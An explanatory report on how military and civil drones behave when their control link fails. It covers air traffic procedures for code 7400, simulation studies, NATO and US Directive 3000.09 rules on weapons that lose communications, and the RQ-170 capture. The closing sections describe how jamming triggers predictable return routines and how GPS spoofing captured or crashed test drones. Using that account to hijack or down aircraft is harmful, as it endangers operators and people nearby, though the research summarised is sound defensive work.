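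Germany tried to certify the Euro Hawk, a surveillance aircraft based on the American Global Hawk high-altitude drone. The German defense ministry dropped the project in May 2013, after estimating that certification would cost another 500 to 600 million euros with no guarantee of success. The main obstacles were the lack of an approved collision-avoidance system and gaps in the technical documentation, and the lost-link routine was at most a secondary problem.

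When the link works, a remote pilot can turn away from other traffic on a controller's instructions. When it fails, the drone has to avoid other aircraft by itself, or everyone else has to keep clear of it. STANAG 4671 leaves collision-avoidance requirements to other approvals, so meeting it would not have solved the Euro Hawk's main problem. Without a proven collision-avoidance system, safety after a lost link depends mostly on air traffic controllers.

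### Code 7400

An aircraft's transponder answers radar signals with a four-digit code. Many drones switch to code 7400 when they lose their link, as the Triton did over the Persian Gulf. Some older drones use 7600, the general code for radio failure.

The FAA introduced a procedure for code 7400 in October 2016 with the notice *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), and moved it into the standing orders for controllers the following April. The current version, in the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, has four steps:

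1. Find out the drone's lost-link procedure from its special airworthiness certificate or its Certificate of Waiver or Authorization.
2. Coordinate with others as needed so that the drone can carry out the procedure.
3. Tell the supervisor, when feasible, so that someone can document the event.
4. If the drone departs from its procedure or has another problem, turn to the rules for emergencies.

A lost link is therefore not automatically an emergency for a US controller, but it becomes one when the drone does something unexpected, as the Fire Scout did in 2010.

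Britain has since adopted the code. According to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400 the UK introduces a new code for UAS*, operators in controlled airspace typically brief local controllers on the lost-link procedure before takeoff. When 7400 appears, controllers look up the procedure and keep the airspace along the route clear. If the drone flies a substantially different route, they treat it as they would any unknown aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had not officially recognized the code at the time.

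The code shows that nobody is steering the aircraft, but not where it is going. Under the US procedure, the controller has to look that up in the drone's permissions, which have no standard format. FAA researchers noted in 2019 that a controller might have trouble finding the lost-link route when it was needed. FAA and NASA experiments have examined how much this matters.

### What controllers need to know, and when

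Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, compared procedures already in use. Twelve retired controllers, averaging 25 years' experience in approach control, handled simulated traffic into Los Angeles. One aircraft in each run was a drone modeled on the Predator. In the three lost-link conditions, the drone turned for home after one minute, turned for home after eight minutes, or stayed on its planned course and returned to its mission altitude. In a fourth condition it made an emergency landing because of low oil pressure, and in a fifth nothing went wrong. Each controller worked every condition twice, in 17-minute runs.

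Safety, efficiency and workload did not differ significantly between the procedures. On average, aircraft came too close to each other 0.6 times per run. The figure was highest when the drone turned back after one minute (0.83) and lowest for the emergency landing (0.46), but with twelve participants a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The controllers did have clear preferences, ranking staying on course first, followed by the late turn, the early turn and the emergency landing.

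This is weak evidence that lost-link procedures make no difference to traffic. The participants knew this busy airspace very well, and the FAA had already agreed to most of the procedures because they caused little disruption. As Fern and colleagues point out, the experiment also had no runs without a drone, so it could not show whether the drone's mere presence made the work harder.

The FAA then studied how to give controllers the lost-link route. For the area around airports, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues built lost-link routes into published departure and arrival procedures like those crewed aircraft already use (*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, 2019). Five pairs of controllers handled simulated link losses during departure, cruise and arrival, and rated the procedures effective. The researchers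 concluded that some airports might need their own versions, for example with or without a holding turn, but that each airport should use its version consistently.

The same group measured how much time controllers need in the airspace between airports. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), ten working controllers each handled 14 scenarios in a simplified version of airspace managed from Oakland, California. The researchers varied two delays. The first, from the appearance of code 7400 until the controller learned the lost-link route, lasted one or four minutes. The second, from then until the drone's first turn off its old route, lasted two or four minutes.

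The study also varied how the controller received the route. The drone's pilot read it over the radio, a supervisor handed over a written copy, or it appeared on the controller's screen, ready to accept with a click. The controller had to enter the route into the traffic system so that neighboring sectors would know where the drone was going.

| How the route arrived | Average time until the final route was entered | Controllers' rating of the method (1 = very negative, 10 = very positive) |
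|---|---|---|
| Pilot reads it out | 228 seconds | 4.0 |
| Written copy | 110 seconds | 7.2 |
| Automatic, on screen | 63 seconds | 9.9 |

When the pilot read out the route, controllers had to hear, check and type seven elements. On average, they finished almost two minutes after a drone on the shorter delay had turned. With the automatic method, one controller never entered the route because he did not notice the small marker signaling it.

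Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the drone's route within two minutes and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly without automation. The two-minute limit is a judgment, since the tests used only one and four minutes. Controllers could cope with waiting four minutes for the route but disliked it. Four minutes was the longest delay before a turn that the researchers tried, so they could not show that it is enough. Controllers wanted more time before the turn, and nearly all the entries were complete within seven minutes. The advice rests on workload, ratings and late entries, because no lost-link drone came too close to another aircraft in any run.

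The researchers also had to decide whether a drone should start its turn a set time after it begins transmitting 7400 or at a named point on its existing route. They chose the named point because a controller can then enter the new route at once, without working out where the aircraft will be when a timer runs out. The Army's Shadow instead heads for its holding point when its timer runs out, wherever the aircraft is.

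The waiting period begins when the drone declares its link lost. A 2020 working paper for an ICAO panel proposed that a drone should do this after no more than 30 seconds near an airport and no more than four minutes elsewhere. If regulators combined the longer limit with the FAA researchers' advice, a drone could fly on for ten minutes after its link failed. At 214 knots, the cruising speed of the simulated turboprop, it would cover about 36 nautical miles in that time.

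### When the predictable route is a busy one

Flying straight on is easy to predict, but it can take a drone into heavy traffic. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues examined this in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, using a fast computer simulation without human controllers. They simulated an uncrewed version of the Cessna 208, a small cargo plane, flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas among about 4,700 real flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022. They ran eleven flights on each of nine routes, at ten-minute intervals, for a total of 99.

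The lost-link routes followed 2023 guidance from RTCA, an American aviation standards body. Under this guidance, an arriving drone that loses its link continues as far as its last clearance allows. If it is already on a published arrival route, it completes that route. It then flies to the starting point of the published approach and lands. The simulated drones had not yet joined an arrival route, so they flew directly to that starting point.

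Because the recorded aircraft could not react to the drone, the researchers counted how many came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of it. A controller or pilot would probably have had to move each of these aircraft. From three directions, the lost-link procedure made little difference, with a median of three such aircraft per flight compared with two or three on the normal route.

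From the southeast, the direct route crossed Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. Controllers had to move a median of six aircraft for that route, compared with five for the normal route and three for a detour around the busy area. Even if a controller could foresee the direct route, it could still require moving twice as many aircraft as the detour.

Timing also mattered. Flights on the same route could meet very different numbers of aircraft, ranging in the most extreme case from none to eight. The results cover one airport on one morning of good weather, which is too little to set a general rule, but they suggest that operators should check a lost-link route for likely traffic as well as simplicity. A drone that plans such a detour for itself after losing its link would be harder to certify than one with a fixed route. DASA explains that the NATO code allows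 automatic contingency routines because they are programmed in advance and their results are predictable. Software whose actions the crew or controllers cannot predict must meet additional requirements.

### What the rules leave out

All these rules work best when links fail by accident. The scope of the first edition of STANAG 4671 excludes the security of the link against deliberate interference, although the standard requires protection against electromagnetic interference and its glossary counts intentional disturbances as interference. GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, lists the same exclusion for the later edition. NATO expects national authorities to cover link security through other approvals. A certificate under STANAG 4671 is therefore good evidence that a drone can cope with a broken antenna or another aircraft's radio, but not with a jammer.

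The air traffic procedures also depend on peacetime conditions. Controllers need radar, a working transponder and other pilots who follow instructions. In a war, anyone with a suitable receiver can learn from code 7400 that nobody is controlling the aircraft, and a predictable route makes the aircraft easier to ambush.

The NATO code also excludes carrying and releasing weapons, so national authorities have to add their own rules. DASA asks designers to consider making weapons enter a predetermined safe state when the link is lost, and adding safeguards so that corrupted data cannot arm them. An armed drone built this way would not begin an attack after losing contact, unlike strike drones that finish an attack after jamming.

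Many military drones fall outside these rules. NATO left designs that predate the code, such as the Predator and the original Reaper, to each country's authority, and it excluded operation from ships. An air force can fly an uncertified drone in closed airspace or over a battlefield. Over the high seas, it can fly one with "due regard", meaning the state takes responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Small attack drones and long-range one-way attack drones do not need agreed terms for sharing airspace with airliners, so their makers have little reason to seek a certificate. Uncrewed ships have separate maritime rules.

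NATO allows a drone to be certified with special military modes that would make it less safe than the airworthiness code requires, as long as those modes are reliably separated from the basic system when inactive. The drone could then follow an approved lost-link route in peacetime and a different one in war.

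## US Directive 3000.09 on weapons that lose communications

NATO's airworthiness code leaves weapons to national authorities. In the United States, the main policy on what an armed machine may do by itself is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It applies on land, at sea and in the air, and for its first ten years it contained a rule specifically for lost links. The directive is an internal order that binds only the department, which can rewrite it without asking Congress.

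The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons comes from the directive. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in to stop an attack. The directive does not ban any of these classes. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process, while autonomous weapons need extra approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies.

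### The 2012 clause

The rule on lost links comes from the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" and required designers to make sure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

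The clause allowed a weapon that lost communications to attack a target an operator had already selected. If the operator had chosen a truck and a jammer then cut the link, the drone could still hit the truck. It could also fly home, circle or keep filming. The Reaper's return-to-base routine met the requirement because the aircraft flies home without firing.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage. Without the lost-communications clause, a manufacturer could have called a drone semi-autonomous because a person chose its targets in normal operation, even if software chose them whenever the link failed. Under the clause, a weapon with that fallback could not qualify for the easier approval route.

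Designers could still choose any link timeout and any default behavior that did not involve attacking new targets. The clause did not limit how old the operator's choice of target could be, although a separate rule required weapons to complete attacks within the time that commanders intended. It also did not apply to weapons on crewed platforms, such as a missile that loses its datalink after a fighter pilot fires it.

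The directive has always excluded mines, unarmed drones, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A first-person-view drone that a pilot steers into its target arguably belongs in this last group, at least until someone adds software that can complete the attack.

The clause set a condition for skipping senior review, not an absolute ban. Three top officials could still approve a weapon that failed the condition. In May 2017, the Department of Defense made an administrative revision that updated titles and references but left the clause unchanged.

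### What the 2023 version has instead

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023, omits the earlier clause on lost communications. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, which was already in the 2012 glossary. It gives no reason for the deletion.

Officials presented the update as a clarification. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news article, also described the core as unchanged. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original directive, discussed what he considered the most significant changes in *Noteworthy* (2023) but did not mention the missing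 clause. This suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters thought other provisions already covered lost links.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version | What changes for a weapon that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Explicit clause for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No clause | Only general rules apply |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those on uncrewed platforms must meet the clause | They must have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously | A search mode that starts only after jamming still triggers a review |
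| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a type or model does not count | It is harder to pass off "any tank" as an operator's choice |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints | The weapon has more limits to respect on its own |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves as required | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | The standard is softer |
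| Minimizing failures | No explanation of the term | Reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives | Designers need not make the weapon stop whenever it loses its link |

Under both versions, a weapon that cannot keep an attack within its limits must end the attack or get new input from the operator. If the link is down, it cannot get that input and must end the attack. A weapon that loses its link but can stay within its limits may continue. For example, if a commander allows attacks on selected targets within a ten-kilometer square for 30 minutes and the link fails after five, the weapon may continue for the remaining 25.

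A default behavior also has to cover what the weapon does after ending an attack. A Reaper can carry its missiles home, but a one-way attack drone may have no way to land. It then has to crash somewhere or circle until its power runs out, and the directive leaves that choice to the designers.

The 2023 version comes closest to addressing jamming in its note on minimizing failures. According to the definition, minimizing failure does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". If every weapon had to break off when its link failed, an enemy could stop an attack just by switching on a jammer. The new wording keeps anyone from reading such a rule into the directive. The wording does not permit a weapon to choose new targets after jamming, since the rules on autonomous weapons still apply.

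### Three drones that lose their link

Suppose an operator marks one tank in a drone's camera image, the software locks on, and a jammer cuts the link. Both versions of the directive class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the tank and both definitions include terminal guidance toward a selected target. The drone may therefore finish the attack. If the lock shifts to a tractor and the drone hits it, the department would call this an unintended engagement. Testing should have made this unlikely, but a single accident would not make the drone an autonomous weapon.

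A drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator selects a column of tanks and the drone decides which vehicle to hit. The 2023 glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. If the drone is jammed after the operator selects the column, it may still attack any tank in it.

It is hard to know whether the column is still the one the operator selected. At 30 km/h, tanks move 5 km in ten minutes, and in that time the column may split up or another may arrive. If the software can recognize tanks but not this particular column, the weapon can be relied on to attack the selected tanks only if no others are nearby. Both versions of the directive accept a similar assumption for "fire and forget" munitions, which find their target after launch, but require tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in view when the seeker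 switches on. The assumption is often reasonable for a missile in flight for a minute, but much less so for a drone that has been out of contact for half an hour.

Finally, suppose the operator's instruction is to attack any tank if the link fails. Nobody has selected a particular tank or formation, and the 2023 definition of "specific target group" explicitly excludes "a general class of targets". The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval, even if it uses this mode only under jamming. It would also have needed approval under the 2012 version, because it failed the lost-communications clause. But that version did not define "specific target group", so a developer could have argued that all the tanks in one valley were a group. Scharre considered the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive.

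The three drones could be the same aircraft with the same camera. Their class depends on their software and on how their users intend to employ them, so a software update can change it. Under the directive, turning an existing semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one requires a senior review, and commanders may not modify a weapon in the field to avoid that review.

### Is the 2023 version weaker?

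Both the original directive and the 2023 version require senior approval for a drone designed to look for new targets after losing its link, so they are about equal on the central point. Lawfare similarly judged the 2023 version clearer but not very different in substance.

The new version is stricter in some respects. The old clause applied only to uncrewed platforms that had lost communications, while the rule about autonomous modes applies to any weapon, regardless of its launch platform or what activates the mode. It would cover a missile that is fired from a crewed ship and starts searching when a timer runs out. The limits on area also matter more when nobody can recall the weapon. Scharre concluded from these limits that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

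The 2023 version is weaker on unintended behavior. A drone might lose sight of its marked tank behind smoke and then lock on to the nearest similar object. Its developer could say that the drone is intended only to find the same tank again, so it has no autonomous mode. The 2012 clause would have required the developer to design the drone not to attack a different tank while it was without communications. The 2023 version leaves this to its general rules on robustness and testing, which require only sufficient confidence and acceptable levels of risk.

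Those general rules do impose some requirements relevant to lost links. Weapons must work as expected against enemies taking "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for a drone include jamming. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can also order extra tests for each new operating state (the system's current status) and for changes in how a weapon moves from one state to another. Losing and regaining a link are changes of this kind, and the Reaper crash at Kanoya showed how dangerous they can be.

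The 2023 directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. After a lost link nobody can send that command, so an AI-enabled weapon would have to detect the problem and stop by itself. The principle is general, so engineers have to work out what it requires of a drone under jamming, whereas the 2012 clause stated the requirement directly.

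The 2023 version is therefore about as strict as the original on deliberate designs and less strict on accidents. Its policy on lost links also depends almost entirely on definitions. If a later edition broadened "specific target group" to include a type of vehicle, a jammed drone could attack any tank without a senior review, even if the communications rules stayed the same.

### Senior review, waivers and uncrewed vehicles

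An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

Before development, reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the weapon will end an attack or request input from its operator if it cannot stay within its limits. Before fielding, they check the results of tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that programmers can quickly correct unintended behavior. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures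 differ substantially from those of the approved version.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, three officials had to request the waiver together. Scharre pointed out that the 2023 version changed an "and" to an "or", so one official can now request it alone. The 2012 version also barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception, but another part of the directive still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all such weapons, so a waiver would not remove every legal check. Lost links are a likely reason for an urgent request, since a force that suddenly meets heavy jamming will want weapons that work without a link.

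The exemptions for defensive weapons have grown too. In 2012, a supervised autonomous weapon could skip senior review if it defended a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and did not select humans as targets. People on site could switch it off by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Scharre noted that it does not limit these weapons to defending against sudden or massed attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a four-legged robot.

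This exemption is the most troubling change for lost links. An uncrewed boat might carry a gun that shoots at approaching drones while an operator watches from shore. If the link fails, the gun may still work but nobody can stop it. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, even during a failure, and it lists degraded communications among those failures. Together, these definitions imply that the gun must cease fire or that someone must have another way to stop it, but the directive does not say so explicitly. A program office that believes its weapon is exempt must document that conclusion but does not need the senior officials to agree.

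DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to name weapons that had gone through the review process or would do so. Public information therefore does not show whether the senior officials have ever approved a weapon that searches for targets after losing its link.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

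On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.) CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the 2012 original had to be renewed, canceled or certified as current within five years.

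By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the 2023 edition still appeared to be the latest public version, so nobody outside the government could know whether the department planned to restore the clause on lost communications.

The memorandum does not mention lost links, but it requires military AI to be both controllable and robust, and these goals can conflict when a link is lost. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and an operator can do neither without a connection. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which favors a weapon that keeps operating under jamming. The memorandum also calls for measures to keep adversaries from disabling or degrading AI systems that troops depend on, and a drone that turns back whenever someone jams it would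 do little to meet that aim.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update could speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Shorter testing would matter especially for lost-link behavior, because faults may appear only when the link fails. The Fire Scout that flew toward Washington in 2010 had such a fault, even though its fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours.

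Analysts disagree about how far the definitions should change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them but keeping the basic structure, in which the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on who judges the target. CSIS would go further and treat the whole software chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Because the 2023 version handles lost links through its definitions, either change could affect what a weapon may do after jamming.

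### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put limits into law so the department could not remove them on its own. The most detailed bill is Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. It would apply in addition to the directive and would exempt missile defense and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. For every other use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system, the department would have to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending it.

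The bill has no provision on lost links. Its main requirement is "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" when someone decides to use such a system to kill. Because these are alternatives, approval before launch would be enough, and a drone that then lost its link could still finish an attack on a chosen tank.

Another provision, which could have more effect, would require a commander or operator to verify any target for five years using a second source, or data that does not come exclusively from AI. An operator can do this before launch for a marked tank or a known column, but nobody can do it for a tank that a drone finds after losing contact. Read literally, the bill would therefore rule out searching for new targets after jamming during those five years, even though this provision is not a rule about communications. The department might argue that verifying a type of target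 in advance is enough, and the bill does not settle the point.

The annual defense bill is another route. A Senate committee's draft for 2027 includes provisions on human judgment and responsibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that legislators were also discussing rules on testing and incident reporting. Incident reports could fill a gap if they covered attacks that went wrong after a weapon lost its link. People outside the Air Force know how the Predator's and Reaper's return routines failed only because accident reports were published.

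### Critics, defenders and the UN talks

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the 2023 directive for its vague terms, its waiver and the secrecy around reviews. The group knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the 2012 version, and an official it asked would not comment on individual systems. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which examined the directive with Human Rights Watch, added that the policy does not bind the CIA and does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard that every weapon has to meet. Both groups thought the directive should restrain the development of autonomous weapons but could make it easier.

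Defenders of the policy partly agree with this description. Horowitz said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought the update turned an unclear review into a procedure developers could follow. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States never had a rule requiring a "human in the loop", although officials often cite one, and that forces need autonomy where communications are unreliable. The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy treats the word "appropriate" as a flexible term.

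The dispute over lost links is about when a person has to exercise judgment. If judgment before launch is enough, a weapon can operate without a link for as long as its commander's limits allow, but if someone must be able to change the decision until the strike, the weapon has to stop when the link fails. The directive clearly treats judgment before launch as enough when an operator has selected the target, since it accepts fire-and-forget munitions, which may be impossible to call back. The critics have a stronger case when software chooses the target, because the directive then relies on a review whose results the public cannot see.

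The same disagreement exists in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. According to Scharre, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the American position there. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets it to mean that commanders and operators must keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override a weapon. This is stricter than the directive, at least for a munition already in flight. The Harvard clinic noted in 2023 that the United States, Russia, China and several other military powers had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty. It remains unclear whether any eventual agreement would contain a specific rule on lost links.

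## The capture of the RQ-170 over Iran and the danger of predictable behavior

Air traffic controllers want to know in advance what a drone will do when it loses its link, and so does anyone who wants to stop or capture it. The best-known case is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone that Iran obtained in late 2011. An Iranian engineer said Iran had triggered the aircraft's automatic return and then misdirected it. American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published data that would settle the matter.

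### What is known about the loss

Lockheed Martin designed the RQ-170 to avoid radar, and a US Air Force squadron based in Nevada flew it. Fewer than ten were in operation, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* that the lost aircraft was working for the CIA. NATO's force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of it over the west of the country.

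Contact with the RQ-170 ended on 29 November. Iran announced on 4 December that it had the drone, and on 8 December state television showed it with a dented left wing but otherwise largely intact, with banners hiding its underside. ABC News' *Obama* (2011) reported that President Obama confirmed the loss on 12 December by telling reporters, "We have asked for it back."

Loren Thompson, a defense analyst and Lockheed consultant cited in Dawn (2011), said the RQ-170 had a return-to-base routine like the Predator's. In the Iranian account, this routine ran as designed but on false information, while in the American account, something on the aircraft failed and the routine did not bring it home.

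### The Iranian claim

Iranian media first reported that the military had shot the drone down. In mid-December, an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft gave a more detailed account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said specialists had jammed the command link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. The method he described did not require breaking into the command link.

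A drone flying home steers until its measured position matches the stored position of its base. If false signals shift the measured position 200 km east of the true one, the drone will end up 200 km west of the base.

Jamming the link is the most plausible part of the claim. Officials told Dawn that Iran was unlikely to have done it, because the control system was highly encrypted and used a direct link to a satellite. Encryption stops an enemy from sending false orders but does not prevent jamming. The satellite link is a better reason for doubt, since an antenna aimed at the sky picks up less from a jammer on the ground. If Iran did cut the link, the automatic return should have started, as the engineer said.

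Iran's claim that it used false navigation signals is harder to accept. GPS satellites broadcast civilian signals, whose format is public, and encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to imitate. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", but they describe some experts' suggestion that Iran could have avoided the encryption by jamming the military signals and imitating the civilian ones. This could have worked if the drone was designed to fall back on civilian GPS, but whether it was is not publicly known.

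American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 steered mainly by inertial navigation, which calculates a position from the aircraft's own accelerations and turns. This weakens the claim but does not refute it, because many inertial systems use GPS to correct their errors.

A soft landing at a chosen spot would have been harder still. Iran would have had to track the drone's true position closely, which Lockheed had designed the aircraft to prevent, although radar could detect it more easily as it descended. The engineer said that the landing site was at almost the same altitude as the home base, and that the difference of a few meters had damaged the drone's underside. That would explain the banners, but so would a rough landing for any other reason. He also claimed, without giving technical details, that cracking the drone's protected GPS had been no harder than Iran's hacking of Google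 security certificates.

Iran Times pointed to the gap between the drone's loss and Iran's announcement, which suggests that someone may have found the aircraft by chance up to five days after it came down. Iran could also have kept quiet while it recovered the drone, so the delay is only weak evidence against its claim to have brought the aircraft down.

### The American account

US officials stressed that the drone had not returned to base. Thompson argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* that a software or mechanical failure was likely because the automatic return did not start. But a drone returning on false positions would not have reached its base either, so its absence is consistent with both a malfunction and deception. Better evidence for a malfunction is that several Predators had failed to complete the same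 kind of routine with no sign of enemy interference.

Any account of the loss must also explain why the aircraft was in one piece. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?* (2011), the analyst Dan Goure saw two possibilities, an electronic attack or a "glitch in the command-and-control system". A ten-week CIA review favored a glitch. According to Fox News, investigators thought that one of the drone's three main data streams had started sending bad information to its operator. They asked whether the operator had then landed the aircraft by mistake, which would explain its condition. A congressional official familiar with the review said the loss was "not the result of Iranian interference or jamming".

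The investigators could not reproduce the fault, and they did not have the aircraft. The Air Force said it knew the cause but declined to give details, according to SecurityWeek. Government Executive reported that officials said there was no evidence of hacking, but noted that it was not clear how they would know. If the downlink fails too, the owner has only the data received up to that moment, which would not show any spoofing that began afterward.

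A malfunction remains the more likely explanation because it requires only one serious fault on a fairly new aircraft, while the Iranian account requires successful jamming, an exploitable navigation system, close tracking of a stealth aircraft and a controlled landing. But the public evidence does not rule out the Iranian account. The survey *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms* calls the circumstances of the capture "unverified and controversial".

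### The Texas experiments

In June 2012, about six months after the capture, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested whether false GPS signals could control a drone in flight. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about five feet (1.5 meters) long, a type that police forces used. Its navigation software combined civilian GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors.

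The drone hovered automatically at about 60 feet (18 meters) while the team transmitted from a hilltop 620 meters away. The false signals closely matched the real ones at first, then overpowered them, and the drone's receiver followed the false ones. When the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot made it descend. Humphreys told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that a safety pilot took over at about 10 feet to prevent a crash.

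The drone's other sensors did not protect it from the false GPS signals. It measured its height only with the altimeter, but its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so a false speed was enough to corrupt the estimate. The GPS receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the rest, but the false signals were all consistent with one another, so the check discarded none of them. A second sensor helps only if the software treats a mismatch between sensors as a warning.

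University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The test was much easier than what Iran claimed to have done. The target used unencrypted civilian signals, hovered at close range and belonged to the team, which had to know the drone's true position to within meters in real time. The team also did not jam the command link or trigger a return, the first half of the Iranian account. At the time, it was planning a test on a moving drone from 10 km away.

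Kerns, Shepard and colleagues worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured if the attacker can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its own position and velocity. They distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, which try to avoid detection by both the GPS receiver and the navigation software. *Drones in Distress* (2019) explains that a covert attacker must monitor the drone accurately and may be able to impose only small changes, while an overt attacker can impose any position but risks discovery.

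Kerns and colleagues simulated what an attacker could do after capture and concluded that a drone might fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In their field test, they captured a helicopter drone and achieved rudimentary control, but the navigation errors became unrecoverable and it crashed. Shepard and colleagues had already noted that crashing a drone with false signals is not difficult, but that fine control, which the Iranian engineer claimed, is difficult.

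Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, criticized the 2014 model for ignoring the fail-safe modes that consumer drones enter when GPS fails, and found that these modes could help a hijacker. The designers had planned for harmless dropouts, such as those between tall buildings, so some drones hovered until a signal came back and then accepted it, regardless of who sent it. In field tests and simulations, the researchers could push four consumer models in directions of their choice.

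In tests described in *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022), a newer drone, the DJI Mavic 2 Pro, rejected false GPS signals and kept its original home point, although its handheld controller accepted them. The researchers assumed that the manufacturer had added a countermeasure but could not identify it. Unlike the Texas team's signals, theirs were not synchronized with the real ones, so the result does not show that the drone would withstand a more sophisticated attack.

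### How an enemy can use a known default

Spoofing is the most demanding way to exploit a lost-link routine, and an enemy who knows the default may need only a jammer. If a surveillance drone flies home whenever its link fails, an enemy can end its mission by jamming the link, without having to shoot it down. Many commercial defenses against drones rely on this kind of response. Noh and colleagues describe systems that jam the control link and satellite navigation to make an intruding drone hover or land.

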